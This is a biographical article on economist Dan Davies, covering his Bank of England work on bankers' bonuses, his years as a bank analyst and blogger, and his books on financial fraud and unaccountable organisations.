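# Dan Davies: from Bank of England economist to author of The Unaccountability Machine

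## Career at the Bank of England and as a bank analyst

Dan Davies is a British economist and author who writes about banks, financial fraud and how large organisations make decisions. He began as an economist at the Bank of England, spent about sixteen years researching bank shares, and then turned to consulting and writing. His best-known books are *Lying for Money* (2018), on fraud, and *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), on how organisations escape responsibility for their decisions. Some book sites confuse him with another Dan Davies, the journalist who wrote *In Plain Sight* (2014), a biography of the television presenter and sex offender Jimmy Savile.

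Davies has readers in finance and well beyond it. The MetaFilter post *try to analogise these great matters of state to your daily life* links to his work in the Guardian, the New Yorker, the Financial Times and the Washington Post. Patrick McKenzie, a writer who used to work at the payments company Stripe, interviewed him in 2024 and told him that one idea in *Lying for Money* had made Stripe "many millions of dollars" (McKenzie, *Balancing control and chaos, with Dan Davies*).

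Most of the dates for this part of Davies's career come from his own remarks. He was at the Bank of England when Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995, and the Bank published an article under his name in spring 1997. When he left the share business in August 2014, he said he had spent sixteen years in it, so he probably started in about 1998. He has also mentioned an MSc, which he took after writing the article.

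### The regulatory economist

A regulatory economist works on the rules that apply to banks and on how officials supervise them. In the mid-1990s the Bank of England still supervised British banks, so its economists worked close to the supervisors. Davies told McKenzie that his office was next door to the man who took the blame for the collapse of Barings. Nick Leeson, who ran Barings' Singapore office, bankrupted the bank through losses on huge positions in futures and options on Japanese share indices.

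The Bank wanted to know whether traders' bonuses encouraged this sort of gamble, so it sponsored a study by Margaret Bray, an economist then at the London School of Economics. The Irish Times reported on the study in *B of E probes traders' bonuses*, which included a spokesman's assurance that the Bank did not want to interfere in how financial firms pay their staff. Davies worked with Bray and drew on their research for "Remuneration and risk", a five-page article in the Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (1997).

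The article is about a trader who has wide discretion over the firm's money and earns a bonus on the profit. Davies pointed out that such a trader has limited liability. He shares in the gains, but his employer can hardly ever make him pay back a loss, and unless he has broken the law the worst it can do is sack him. His pay therefore behaves like a call option, a contract that gains value when a price rises above a set level and costs its holder nothing more when the price falls. In the simplest case, with a salary *w*, a bonus rate *b* and trading revenue *R*, the trader receives

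*w* + *b* × max(*R*, 0).

Options become more valuable as the underlying price becomes more volatile, and so does this bonus. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent. A trader with an even chance of making or losing £1 million can expect an average bonus of £50,000. If he bets £10 million at the same odds, his expected bonus rises to £500,000. The firm's expected revenue is zero in both cases, but it could now lose ten times as much.

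A lump-sum bonus for hitting a profit target causes a different problem. A trader just short of the target has a strong incentive to gamble, while one just past it has a strong incentive to stop, so managers cannot easily tell on a given day whether to encourage or restrain him. Davies suggested making the targets less sharp. He also discussed charging traders for the capital that supports their positions and capping total pay, although a trader can leave for a firm without a cap. Another remedy was to defer bonuses and cut them if results deteriorated, but he noted that employees disliked this and that firms mostly used deferral to stop people leaving.

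The article came out just after NatWest's investment banking arm had discovered a £50 million trading loss, and the press treated it as an attack by the Bank on City pay. The Independent's *Overpaid City whiz-kids squeezed after pounds 50m loss* overstated Davies's rank, calling him a "senior Bank of England official", and misspelled his name as Davis. Halstead (1997), in *For a lot of dollars more*, called him a financial strategist and reported an objection from the pay consultancy Towers Perrin that if some banks began to punish bad years, anyone with talent would move to a bank that guaranteed bonuses.

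In *A long-dated call* (2009), the economist John Quiggin credited Davies with identifying the danger of bankers' bonuses long before the financial crisis. Davies replied in the comments that he had been "a junior tick", 23 years old, and that the Bank had let him write the article only because Bray was supervising him. He called it "stunningly unoriginal" because, he said, everybody was saying this sort of thing at the time. (He wrongly dated the article to 1996 and wrongly placed Bray at Birkbeck College.) He also described how some proprietary traders, who trade with the bank's own money, got lucky in January and then tried to stay in government bonds for the other eleven months.

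Davies later commented under Quiggin's post that the Wall Street firms closest to his ideal scheme, with the longest lock-ins and the most pay in shares, were Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Both failed in 2008, and he concluded that incentives could not be the whole explanation. He told McKenzie that when he reread his old analysis of Barings after about ten years, he decided that he "did not get a single thing right". Leeson had been faxing false profit reports to London, and head office kept sending him borrowed dollars without questioning the reports. A model of bonuses doesn't account for managers who believe a lie, and that gap led Davies to write his book on fraud.

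If he had the 1997 article in mind, the verdict is too severe. The article states plainly that effective controls on risk-taking, and measures to keep employees honest, are essential however a firm designs its bonuses, but it does not explain how those controls fail.

### The equity analyst

Davies has called himself a banker, a stockbroker and an analyst, and all three words refer to the same line of work. An equity analyst researches listed companies and advises investors on their shares. Davies worked on the "sell side", for the firms that carry out share trades, rather than the "buy side", for the fund managers who own the shares. In *the end of a glittering career* (2014), his farewell to the industry on the group blog Crooked Timber, he described the job as writing "a very specialist news service" covering between three and twelve companies, which in his case were banks. Every day he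 had to know anything that might affect whether to invest in them and report it to the broker's clients.

Clients traditionally paid for this research through their trading. Stockopedia's *Can you beat the market using broker buy recommendations* explains that research departments write reports, sales teams telephone fund managers, and the managers send their orders, with commission, to the brokers who have most influenced their thinking. The commission comes out of the fund, so its savers ultimately bear the cost. The broker earns more when clients trade more, whether or not the trades turn out well. Reputation partly restrains analysts, since they put their names to "Buy" and "Sell" recommendations. eFinancialCareers describes this as the one real drawback of the job.

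Banks are hard to value because most of their assets are loans, and what a loan is worth depends on whether the borrower will repay it, which nobody yet knows. Even small errors in valuing the loans matter. If a bank has £100 of loans and has borrowed £95 to make them, the shareholders own the remaining £5, and a £2 loss on the loans takes away 40 per cent of their stake. GlobalCapital's *The FIG Idea*, a column on financial institutions written after the 2008 crisis, complained that investors in bank shares relied heavily on recent price movements and on whether one bank looked cheaper than another. Davies told McKenzie that people treat company accounts as objective facts, when somebody has already decided what will count as earnings and what will count as an asset.

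An analyst cannot inspect a bank's books as a supervisor can, and even a supervisor checks only a fraction of what goes on. Davies once made a bet with a client about how many people it would take to investigate every transaction in a medium-sized financial market. He said in the Rhodes Center Podcast's *How Fraud Explains the Economy* that the London interbank market alone would have needed nearly every chartered financial analyst who had ever qualified, plus every chartered accountant ever to qualify in England, Wales and Scotland, all working full time. They might have found two or three crooked deals a year. He concluded that finance runs on trust because it has no affordable alternative.

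Davies wrote in his farewell post that he was not bitter, "probably because I wasn't sacked", and that he would not have stayed for sixteen years in a business he thought intrinsically immoral.

### The scandals in his biography

Accounts of Dan Davies's career usually draw on one paragraph from his author page at Profile Books, his British publisher. It describes him as a former regulatory economist and an analyst for "a number of investment banks" whose career "has seen him tackle all manner of financial crookedness", including the Swiss Nazi gold affair, the collapse of Anglo Irish Bank, and the LIBOR and foreign exchange scandals.

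The Swiss affair concerned gold that Switzerland received from Nazi Germany during the Second World War, and money that victims of the Nazis had left in Swiss banks. The banks settled with claimants in August 1998. According to the ABA Journal's *Aug. 12 1998 Swiss banks settle Holocaust claims*, a commission led by Paul Volcker, a former US Federal Reserve chairman, had 650 forensic accountants gather data on 4.1 million accounts at 254 banks. The dispute ran through Davies's last years at the Bank of England and into his first as an analyst, so he could have encountered it in either job.

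Anglo Irish Bank lent heavily to property developers until the crash, and the Irish government nationalised it in January 2009. Executives had used circular transactions with another lender to make its deposits look about €7 billion larger than they were. In March 2008 Phil Ingram, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, published a critical report on the most aggressive lenders in British commercial property. Carswell's *Inside the bank that broke Ireland* describes the uproar it caused at Anglo and the bank's efforts to silence criticism. Nothing connects Davies with the report.

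LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was a benchmark for the interest on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of banks submitted estimates of what it would cost them to borrow. Traders at several banks had those estimates raised or lowered to benefit their own positions, and some banks submitted low estimates during the crisis to look healthier. In the foreign exchange scandal, traders at rival banks used chat rooms to share information about clients' orders and coordinate their trades around the time each afternoon when the market set its reference exchange rates. The large LIBOR fines began in 2012, and the first big foreign exchange fines followed in November 2014, a few months after Davies left the industry.

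The biography does not specify his part in these events. Judging by the dates, he was most probably an analyst of them rather than the investigator that "tackle" suggests. Anglo Irish, LIBOR and the foreign exchange inquiries all broke while he was analysing bank shares, and anyone in that job had to work out what bad loans and fines would cost shareholders. The notes to the podcast All Things Risk describe his relation to the Swiss gold affair and Barings more loosely, as "fascination". His role is clear only in the Barings scandal, which the publisher's list omits. He told the Rhodes Center Podcast that it was the first fraud he was ever involved with "on the regulatory side".

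Agreement among the other author pages does not confirm their account, because they share much of the same text. Simon & Schuster, his American publisher, and the Kilkenomics festival print essentially the same paragraph under the heading *Dan Davies*, and Foreign Policy has a shortened version. The paragraph does not name the investment banks or the companies he covered, and it gives no dates. Anyone trying to fill in those details could easily confuse him with someone else of the same name. Janus Henderson's staff page, *Dan Davies*, describes an equity analyst who worked for UBS, Lehman Brothers and Nomura, and who was at Deutsche Bank from 2013 until he joined Henderson in 2016. The author had left the business in 2014, so the page almost certainly describes a different person.

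### Consulting and Frontline Analysts

After 2014 Davies moved into consulting and writing, according to the Financial Times's introduction to its June 2024 interview with him, *Dan Davies* (2024). Frontline Analysts, which has republished the interview, notes that he leads its training. Frontline sells offshore research, in which analysts in one country do financial research for clients in another. The political economist Mark Blyth, who interviewed Davies for the Rhodes Center Podcast, apparently in late 2020, introduced him as the firm's head of research and described it as a credit and risk management company based in Bangalore.

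In *songs my portfolio manager taught me (part 1)*, Davies traces his newsletter, Back of Mind, to an earlier one in which he applied the principles of decision-making he had learned in his "day job as a stock analyst" to the news. While working as an analyst, he also published occasional articles in newspapers and the trade press when his bosses allowed it.

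## Blogging as "dsquared"

While working as an analyst, Davies wrote a blog called D-squared Digest, which he had started by December 2002. The name plays on his initials, and he used "dsquared" when he commented on other people's posts. In July 2003 he joined Crooked Timber, a new group blog whose other members were mostly academics. Healy (2003) announced the launch in *Crooked Timber* on 8 July, and Outside the Beltway's *NEW BLOG* listed Davies among the founders. On 10 July the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote on Crooked Timber (2003) that he had been trying to explain to his wife who Davies was and "why we're now co-bloggers".

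Davies kept his own blog going after he joined Crooked Timber, where he signed his posts "Daniel" and wrote about whatever interested him. In early summer 2004 his subjects included Enron, Walmart, the economy of a prisoner-of-war camp, the conspiracy theorist David Icke and his own bet on John Kerry's share of the vote in the US presidential election.

Davies began publishing his "Shorter" summaries on D-squared Digest in 2003. Their target was Steven den Beste, an engineer who wrote enormously long posts about world affairs on a blog called USS Clueless. Haspel (2002), in *Introducing…Den Beste Digeste*, had already started publishing digests of these posts, one of which he measured at 3,940 words. Davies cut each post to a single sentence. He once apologised for a poor summary by citing information theory, in which random data can't be compressed because it has no patterns to exploit.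 Other bloggers copied the format, and some readers credit Davies with inventing it. Haspel's digests came earlier, but Davies may well have originated the one-sentence version and its name.

The joke led him to a more serious criticism. MetaFilter's *new perspective on things by looking at your fundamental assumptions* (2024) quotes his complaint that technically minded bloggers could imagine themselves in another person's situation, but only with their own values and judgements, and did not try to "see the world through someone else's eyes".

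### The "One-Minute MBA"

In May 2004, fourteen months after the invasion of Iraq, Davies published a post on D-squared Digest explaining how he had known the war was a bad idea. He said he had used three rules from business school for judging a project when the people who supply the forecasts also want it to go ahead.

One of Davies's rules is that good ideas do not need "lots of lies told about them" to win public support. He learned it in an accounting class about stock options, which let employees buy shares in their company at a fixed price. Technology companies praised options as a way to motivate staff but did not want to count them as an expense. The lecturer pointed out that if options were so wonderful, companies would want to report as many as possible.

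The British and American governments had justified the war mainly by saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *Minor factual*, a Crooked Timber post from January 2004, Davies wrote that every word the public had heard about these weapons was "bollocks", including "the" and "and". By his rule, this was evidence against the war as well as against the politicians, because they could have made a good case honestly.

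Some supporters of the war replied that it had at least removed Saddam Hussein. The military historian John Keegan challenged its critics to say why they wished Saddam were still in power, and Davies answered him in *Picking up the gauntlet* (2004). He reckoned that without the invasion, Saddam's regime would have murdered about 3,000 more Iraqis, but the roughly 10,000 the invaders had killed would still be alive. He argued that governments could meanwhile have worked out a "properly resourced plan" for removing Saddam and handling the aftermath. Davies therefore objected to this particular project rather than its stated aim.

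His next rule was "Fibbers' forecasts are worthless". According to the extracts in Fabius Maximus (2015), Davies thought that a dishonest forecast was no use even as a "starting point". People often mark down a forecast they distrust and use what is left, but a liar chooses a figure because it will get the project approved, so nobody can tell how much to take off. Applied to Iraq, the rule excludes the compromise view that the governments had exaggerated but Saddam probably had some weapons.

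Davies had made a similar point in "Vans-O-Doom" (2003), a post about the 25,000 litres of anthrax that nobody could find in Iraq. He described looking for a rented villa near Biarritz using only the owner's telephone directions. It took him six hours, and after four his wife was suggesting that he had never phoned the owner. If they had still been driving around the Pyrenees six weeks later and had found only a public toilet, he wrote, any divorce court would have assumed that he was lying about his "solid information". He argued that someone who claims to know exactly what is there has to produce it, and cannot use the size of France, or Iraq, as an excuse. The post also gave *try to analogise these great matters of state to your daily life* its title.

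The last rule concerned audit. Companies that never compare a finished project with the original projections, Davies wrote, "tend to get exactly the forecasts and projects that they deserve". A manager who faces no consequences for a bad forecast has no reason to make a better one. Roblog's *Dan Davies’s one-minute MBA* (2023) applies this to politics, arguing that voters who never check whether pundits and politicians were right, and go on trusting people already caught lying, have only themselves to blame for the results. Davies later based much of his theory of fraud on what people fail to check.

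People still argue about the post. When sedev (2026) shared it on the technology forum Hacker News, in *Good ideas do not need lots of lies in order to gain*, one reader objected that the example had gone wrong, since companies now record stock options as an expense and many still think them worth granting. Another reader pointed out that almost every useful invention attracts people who exaggerate it, so anyone who judges ideas by fact-checking their loudest supporters will underrate new ones.

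These objections show that people can make bad arguments for a good idea, so the rule gives grounds for suspicion, not proof. They apply less to what Davies said about Iraq, because the false claims there came from the governments that proposed the war and said they had the evidence, not from overexcited bystanders. He wrote the post after the searches had failed, so it is a later account of how he reached his judgement and is not enough by itself to show what he predicted before the invasion.

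### Silence on the financial crisis

Davies had judged the Iraq war as an outsider with no secret information, but he was an insider when the financial crisis came, and he decided not to write about it. He announced this at Crooked Timber in *No comment* (2008) on 22 September, a week after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, when the US government was proposing a $700 billion bailout of the banks.

He gave seven reasons, starting with a lack of time. He said these were probably the most intense weeks he had ever seen in the markets, with the possible exception of August 1998.

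Two more reasons were conflicts of interest. Davies had an economic interest in what happened, although not through his own investments. He was not free to disclose it, and he thought it unethical to write without doing so. He also disliked "talking one's book", which means publicising the reasoning behind an investment in the hope that others will agree and move the price in your favour. He admitted that everyone in the market does this to some extent in conversation, but he would not do it on a website.

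He also had a duty to his clients. They had paid "quite a lot of money" for his research on the crisis and reasonably expected it to be exclusive, so he could not give it away at the same time.

Davies also saw a danger to ordinary readers, who could make decisions based on a post that had gone out of date within hours. He could not promise to keep posts up to date, partly because he might change his mind based on information he couldn't share. He believed that a non-specialist reading a market professional's commentary had at least an even chance of seriously misunderstanding it.

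His final reason was that he was "scared of losing my mojo". An essay on the causes of the crisis would require a long view, but his job was to stay about one step ahead of the market. He wrote that anyone who foresaw the bailout on the Wednesday could have made a lot of money. Someone who foresaw it a week earlier would probably have lost heavily, because prices would have moved against him and forced him to sell before he was proved right. Davies was deliberately avoiding the big picture in case it gave him "a perspective that will cost me money".

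The post drew 148 comments. Many readers thanked him for his honesty, but several thought that the public needed to hear from people who understood the markets. A commenter called Mill said that keeping information for paying clients was fine when it was inessential, but monstrous if it could protect people from an epidemic. Rich Puchalsky, who compiled pollution records for ethical investors, asked, "Have you considered getting another job?" He accepted that the public had no right to Davies's work, but argued that educated people have a duty to use their knowledge for the good of society, and that Davies could have chosen a career in a university, a charity or the media, where he would have been free to speak.

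Davies replied that no reasonable system of ethics gave people a right to his analysis just because they might benefit from it, and he doubted that they would. He said the other careers involved equally serious ethical compromises, and that he would not trust himself if he worked for a think tank. In his view, people had a duty to obey the law and pay their taxes, and "beyond that, it's up to us". He also defended stockbroking as useful work. Companies want money they can keep for a long time, while savers want to be able to get theirs back quickly. A stock market satisfies both, because savers can sell their shares to somebody else without taking money out of the company.

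Davies's argument was weaker here. Puchalsky had already conceded the point about rights, and even Harry, a philosophy professor who was defending Davies, thought that people's obligations went well beyond tax and the law. Another commenter, lemuel pitkin, observed that banks can also turn savings into long-term investment, as they did in Japan after the war. By the end Davies had withdrawn his apology from Puchalsky personally and forbidden him to read any essay he might one day write about the crisis.

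His practical reasons are more convincing than his moral philosophy. He said everything he was thinking was "very specific and very short term". That was valuable to a fund manager making a decision that afternoon, but it would not have helped a voter decide whether to support the bailout. Readers could get the broader picture from economists such as Paul Krugman, whom several commenters recommended.

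The decision also limits what anyone can learn about Davies from his blogs. The archive contains what he wrote about politics and economics, and when. In July 2004, twenty years before *The Unaccountability Machine*, he was already complaining about the phrase "accept responsibility". He wrote that it would be very hard to tell that people had done it unless they announced it. But the archive does not contain the research he sold to clients, so readers cannot use it to check how well he judged banks or when he saw the crisis coming, which is the kind of audit his own third rule recommends. The old posts are also an unreliable guide to his present opinions, since, according to MetaFilter, he has said that some of his writing from before 2014 no longer reflects his values.

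### The Greek debt game

By early 2012 Greece could not repay its debts. It was relying on loans from the "troika" of the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which wanted spending cuts and reforms in return. Commentators on the left and the right agreed that the official plans were obviously wrong. Davies did not support the troika's plan either, but he thought conscientious officials had drawn it up in good faith under "unimaginably difficult political constraints". In *So, what would your plan for Greece be?*, which he posted at Crooked Timber on 16 February 2012, he invited readers to try to devise a better plan.

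He wrote it in the style of a Choose Your Own Adventure book. The reader starts at paragraph 1, makes a decision, and goes to the numbered paragraph it leads to. In the instructions, quoted by The Reformed Broker (2012), the player is a junior member of the "One World Government" who has to propose a solution to the crisis, with an adviser to talk through the consequences of each choice. The proposal has to make economic sense, and there is no point in submitting one that either the troika or the Greek government would reject.

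That last condition makes the game hard. Forgiving most of the debt might suit Greece but not its lenders, who might prefer deeper cuts that could bring down the Greek government. On MetaFilter's *Choose Your Own Greek Fiscal Adventure* (2012), one player reported going from paragraph 1 to 47, 23 and finally 52, "The full Argentina", and another reached the same ending. Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001 and soon afterwards broke the link between its currency and the dollar. The Greek equivalent would be to default and leave the euro.

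Players complained that they had to scroll up and down because the paragraphs weren't linked to each other. Davies claimed that this was deliberate, because international debt negotiations are "cumbersome, inconvenient and irritating too". He also corrected a mistake that had made paragraph 50, and two paragraphs that depended on it, impossible to reach.

Davies did not claim to have a solution. He quoted a saying from London Business School, "Not All Business Problems Have Solutions", and asked players to report where they had finished and whether they felt "bamboozled into something they didn't really want to do". That was a fair question about his game, because he had written all the options and decided what each would lead to. A player who found no good way out had learned how Davies saw the crisis, not necessarily that Greece had no alternative.

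He dealt with part of this problem three weeks later in *“Who’s In Charge Here” by Alan Beattie* (2012), a review of a book by a Financial Times journalist who had been with him at the Bank of England. He explained that the world has no One World Government, and that the real counterparts of Maynard, the adviser in the game, work for international organisations that cannot make anyone do anything. Davies also wrote that someone on Twitter had told him the purpose of protest is to change what is politically possible. He agreed, and wrote that it was as important not to mistake political limits for "Ultimate Reality" as to understand the people working within them. For example, voters can sometimes reverse a parliament's refusal that an official may have to treat as fixed.

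Davies wrote a second game in 2013, about "the Island of Surpyc", which is Cyprus spelled backwards. He wanted to show how a policy that looks stupid from outside can be the best of a bad set of choices. He was still writing about Greece in February 2015, after he had left the share business, but he published his main article on Medium. In *Greece* (2015) he told Crooked Timber's readers that Medium's restrictions on comments tended to produce reasonable, concise ones, and that he was opening a discussion on Crooked Timber "to get plenty of the other kind".

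## The books on fraud and on unaccountable organisations

Davies wrote his first book with his wife, for a publisher that soon disappeared. A copy reached somebody at Profile Books, who emailed Davies to say that he could write a better one and invited him to lunch in London. Davies had recently finished his career as an analyst. He told McKenzie that he really wanted to write a history of financial fraud. The first draft of *Lying for Money* took him a year, and rewriting it took another six months.

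He thought economics left out lies, just as his old explanation of Barings had. Economists study the economy when it is working well, which he compared to studying the brain's structure by looking only at healthy patients. Brain scientists learn a great deal from unusual injuries, and he hoped that frauds would similarly show how people decide what to check.

*Lying for Money* (Davies, 2018) begins with a mistake Davies made about the LIBOR scandal. In July 2012 he was on a trading floor, watching MPs question Bob Diamond, the chief executive of Barclays, about the scandal while the bank's share price fell. The book is clearer than his author biography about his connection to LIBOR. He was his team's specialist on regulation, and he and the colleague who covered Barclays had written about the affair several times, expecting the bank to receive a light punishment. At first they seemed to be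 right. Barclays agreed to pay £59.5 million to the British regulator and $160 million to the US Department of Justice, and normally the matter would have ended there. But the regulators had also published the traders' messages, which appalled the public, and Diamond soon lost his job.

Davies had shown people charts with a gap for 2008 because he considered that year's LIBOR figures "somewhat hypothetical". He knew the numbers were unreliable, but it had not occurred to him that the banks were committing fraud. He concluded that people deny fraud as well as fail to detect it, because the culprits are respectable and the victims hand over their money willingly.

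### Trust is cheaper than checking

Davies said on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 502* that you can make sure information is sound only by checking it or by trusting the person who gave it to you. Trust is much more efficient, because checking takes effort on every deal and fraud is only occasional. His bet about the London interbank market had shown how absurd it would be to check everything. People in a prosperous economy therefore check rather little. Davies calls this a "division of trust", after Adam Smith's division of labour. People in the City of London assume that somebody else has checked a deal for fraud, just as they leave sewing their trousers to somebody else.

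Davies uses what he calls the Canadian Paradox to illustrate how fraud grows where checks are missing. Greek shipowners will agree multimillion-dollar deals on a handshake, yet in 1985 *Forbes* named Vancouver, in a country known for honest business, the "Scam Capital of the World". The shipowners deal with families they have known for generations, so a crooked stranger cannot do business with them. Canadians will do business with a stranger in a nice suit, which lets in fraudsters but also honest people with good business ideas. Davies thinks this openness makes a country richer, even after losses to fraud.

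The paradox works better as an illustration than as a law. Davies admits in a footnote that nobody can properly measure whether Canada has more fraud than other countries. He also told the Rhodes Center Podcast that every combination of high or low trust and high or low fraud exists somewhere.

His next step is that the best amount of fraud is not zero. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) explains this with an example from selling trading cards on eBay as a teenager. Suppose that 5 per cent of buyers falsely say their card never arrived, and each false claim costs the seller $5. Proof of delivery costs 50 cents a parcel. If *p* is the chance of fraud, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of a check that prevents it, the check is worth buying only when

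*c* < *p* × *L*.

Here *p* × *L* is 25 cents, so the seller does better to put up with the cheats. If cheating became common enough, *p* would rise and the proof of delivery would start to pay for itself. This is why Davies calls fraud an equilibrium. People adjust their precautions to the amount of fraud they meet, and fraud settles above zero.

His own example is Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs. It offered an escrow service, which held the buyer's money until the goods arrived. Sellers who didn't use it could charge less, and many buyers preferred the lower price. Some of those sellers eventually took a last batch of orders, kept the money and vanished.

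But the level of fraud that people accept is not necessarily the best one for society. Davies said that a government could have solved Silk Road's problem by making escrow compulsory. He also says that the real cost of fraud is the legitimate business that people no longer dare to do, and a seller weighing 25 cents against 50 leaves that out. Both points justify more checking than individuals would choose, but not checking everything. For example, when regulators made drug companies put a serial number on every packet of pills, much of the trade in fakes moved to unlicensed internet pharmacies.

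### Four kinds of fraud

Davies classifies frauds by what the victim was trusting. The simplest is the long firm, which abuses trust in another person. A trader gets goods on credit, sells them and disappears. Davies gave McKenzie the example of a dealer who takes five BMWs and promises to pay in 90 days. If the dealer had hot-wired them, the police would be looking for them the next morning. Instead, the supplier can visit the yard for three months, see his stolen cars and think business is going well.

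A counterfeit abuses trust in documents or other evidence, such as banknotes, contracts or samples from a gold mine. In a control fraud, the people who run a company take money out of it by legal means, such as salaries and dividends, but justify the payments with profits that do not exist. Bill Black, who investigated crooked American savings banks in the 1980s, invented the term "control fraud".

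Market crimes break the rules that keep people trusting a market, sometimes without anyone lying. In the early 1920s Clarence Saunders, the founder of the Piggly Wiggly supermarkets, bought up his company's shares to trap speculators who had bet on the price falling. He announced this in newspaper advertisements. The stock exchange gave the speculators extra time to find shares elsewhere, and Saunders went bankrupt.

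The Portuguese banknote affair of the 1920s is Davies's great example of a counterfeit. Alves dos Reis had begun his career by forging himself an engineering degree from Oxford, and had learned from it that Portuguese notaries would stamp anything. The Bank of Portugal bought its banknotes from Waterlow & Sons, a respected London printer. Reis forged a contract that authorised him to order more, and Waterlow printed him 200,000 notes of 500 escudos each:

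200,000 × 500 = 100 million escudos.

That was about 1 per cent of Portugal's GDP. Nobody could have spotted the notes by examining them, since they came from the real printer. An investigator caught Reis only because he happened to see two notes with the same serial number next to each other, and the Bank had to recall every 500-escudo note in the country. Everyone who accepted the money relied on Waterlow, Waterlow relied on documents with official stamps, and the notaries who stamped them had checked nothing.

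Davies links the affair to the inflation that followed and to the army coup that led to a dictatorship lasting until 1974. The forgery may well have damaged confidence in the currency, but one of this size can hardly explain a coup by itself.

Most frauds also have to grow, because the fraudster needs new money to hide the old theft. Charles Ponzi offered investors 50 per cent every 90 days. Anyone who put in $100 and left it there for four of these periods was owed

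$100 × 1.5⁴ ≈ $506,

and Ponzi could find it only by taking money from somebody else. Davies makes the same point about Bernie Madoff, who probably kept no more than a few hundred million dollars for himself, although his victims believed they had lost tens of billions.

Profile published *Lying for Money* in Britain in July 2018, and Scribner published it in the United States in March 2021. The American edition is about 10,000 words longer. Davies rewrote several chapters for it, replacing British cases with American ones and adding Theranos, the blood-testing company whose technology did not work.

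Yee's review *Lying For Money* (2021) found Davies's book of the same name light-hearted and entertaining, "with a serious core". Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on Davies’ “Lying for Money” (2018)* is more mixed. It praises the stories but makes some fair criticisms of a book about what happens when nobody checks. Davies provides a short reading list and no formal citations, and he encourages readers not to get bogged down in detail, which the review says is how people get cheated.

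### Why nobody went to jail

After the financial crisis, many people wanted to know why so few bankers had gone to prison. The British edition of *Lying for Money* gives an answer in its account of payment protection insurance (PPI), which was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments in case of illness or unemployment. Banks began selling it with their loans in the early 1990s, often for about four times what an independent insurer would have charged. They gave branch staff sales targets that were impossible to meet honestly. Some staff told customers the insurance was compulsory, and others added it to the paperwork and hoped nobody would notice.

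It was hard to know whom to prosecute. The counter staff had lied, but they were badly paid and afraid of losing their jobs. Their bosses had set the targets but, as far as anyone could tell, had not told them to lie. They had never tried hard enough to find out, the failure Davies had warned about in his blog's rule on audit. As Astral Codex Ten quotes him, "it just wasn’t a crime to run your bank really badly".

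Davies told McKenzie that this was one of the things that led to his next book. If a bank could cheat customers on this scale without anybody having decided to do it, looking for the guilty person would not explain much, so he needed a theory of how organisations make decisions.

### The accountability sink

*The Unaccountability Machine* took Davies about five years to write, including a break in which he wrote a book about the folding-bicycle maker Brompton with its chief executive, Will Butler-Adams. Profile published *The Unaccountability Machine* in Britain on 18 April 2024, and the University of Chicago Press published the American edition in 2025.

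Davies had intended to write about how terrible managers were. He told Salon (*Why the world stopped making sense*, 2025) that after a year he had "an attack of intellectual honesty", which delayed him by about another year. He had realised that nobody could run a modern economy if individuals had to make every decision and answer for it personally. Sometimes people want an official to follow the rules. A judge, for example, should apply the law rather than personal preferences. Davies now had to explain why some arrangements that remove personal responsibility are harmful.

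What Davies calls an accountability sink lets people act as if a rule book or a system had made their decision for them, so that complaints reach nobody who can change it. To create one, a rule must replace someone's judgement and also, according to Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, "prevent the feedback of the person affected by the decision" from changing how the system works. Davies describes an airline passenger who has lost a seat to somebody with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant did not make the decision and cannot reverse it, and company policy does not allow the passenger to speak to anyone who can.

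250bpm's *Accountability sinks* quotes Davies's account of a much worse case. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on a KLM flight from Beijing without import papers. They could not continue to their buyer in Athens or be sent back. The Dutch agriculture department ordered them destroyed, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. KLM later said that the staff had acted "formally correctly" but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies points out that the only safeguard was a vague hope that people who normally had to obey orders would disobey this one.

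The same post describes a case that supports Davies's distinction, although he did not write about it there. In 1991 a Los Angeles air traffic controller, Robin Lee Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had told another plane to wait, and 35 people died. She went back to the control tower and told her supervisor what she thought had happened. Nobody punished her, and investigators could examine the faults in the equipment and in how the tower worked. The public had no culprit to satisfy them, but the information reached people who could prevent another crash.

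### The debt-financed takeover

In his interview with the Financial Times, Davies used the leveraged buyouts of the late 1980s to show how finance can become an accountability sink. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay.

Suppose a company has no debts and generates £100 million in cash a year. Investors buy it for £1 billion, borrowing £800 million of that at 10 per cent, so the company now owes £80 million a year in interest. If its cash falls to £70 million in a bad year, it is £10 million short. Before the takeover, the shareholders could have accepted a smaller dividend, but now the managers announce that they have to close a factory.

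The managers could have proposed closing the factory before the takeover, but then they would have had to justify the decision to the people it affected, and Davies thinks most managers hate that argument. The debt lets them avoid it. In his words, "things that are decisions can be presented as necessities". The managers are telling the truth when they say the interest is due, but it is due only because the investors chose to borrow so much. The factory workers had no say in that, and if they complain to the manager, he will say he cannot cancel the debt.

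Closing the factory may still have been the right decision. It may have been losing money for years, and Davies accepts that the companies investors bought were not always aggressively managed. He objects that nobody has to make the case for closing it. But even with the debt, the managers still choose which factory to close, and a good journalist or trade union could ask them why.

Davies extends the argument to companies that have never been taken over. If managers know that investors could buy any company with a disappointing share price, they will behave as though somebody were about to buy theirs. In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that the social responsibility of a business was to increase its profits. Davies notes that this is ambiguous because it leaves the period and the level of risk unspecified. A duty to maximise "shareholder value", a phrase that Davies says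 Friedman never used in the essay, is much easier to follow because managers can look at the share price. They can also blame unpopular decisions on the market, as governments do when they say the bond market has left them no choice.

### Stafford Beer and management cybernetics

Davies found a way to explain all this in the work of Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British management consultant who had started out in the steel industry. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication, to organisations and called the result management cybernetics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had named cybernetics in the 1940s, after working on a gunsight that could follow an aircraft automatically. Beer's most ambitious project was for Salvador Allende's government in Chile, which wanted to use his ideas to run the economy, but the army overthrew Allende in 1973 before Beer could finish.

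The central idea is variety, the number of different states a system can be in. A panel of ten on/off switches, for instance, has a variety of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby showed that controlling a system takes at least as much variety as the system has. For example, a gate attendant with three permitted responses cannot deal with a passenger whose problem needs a fourth.

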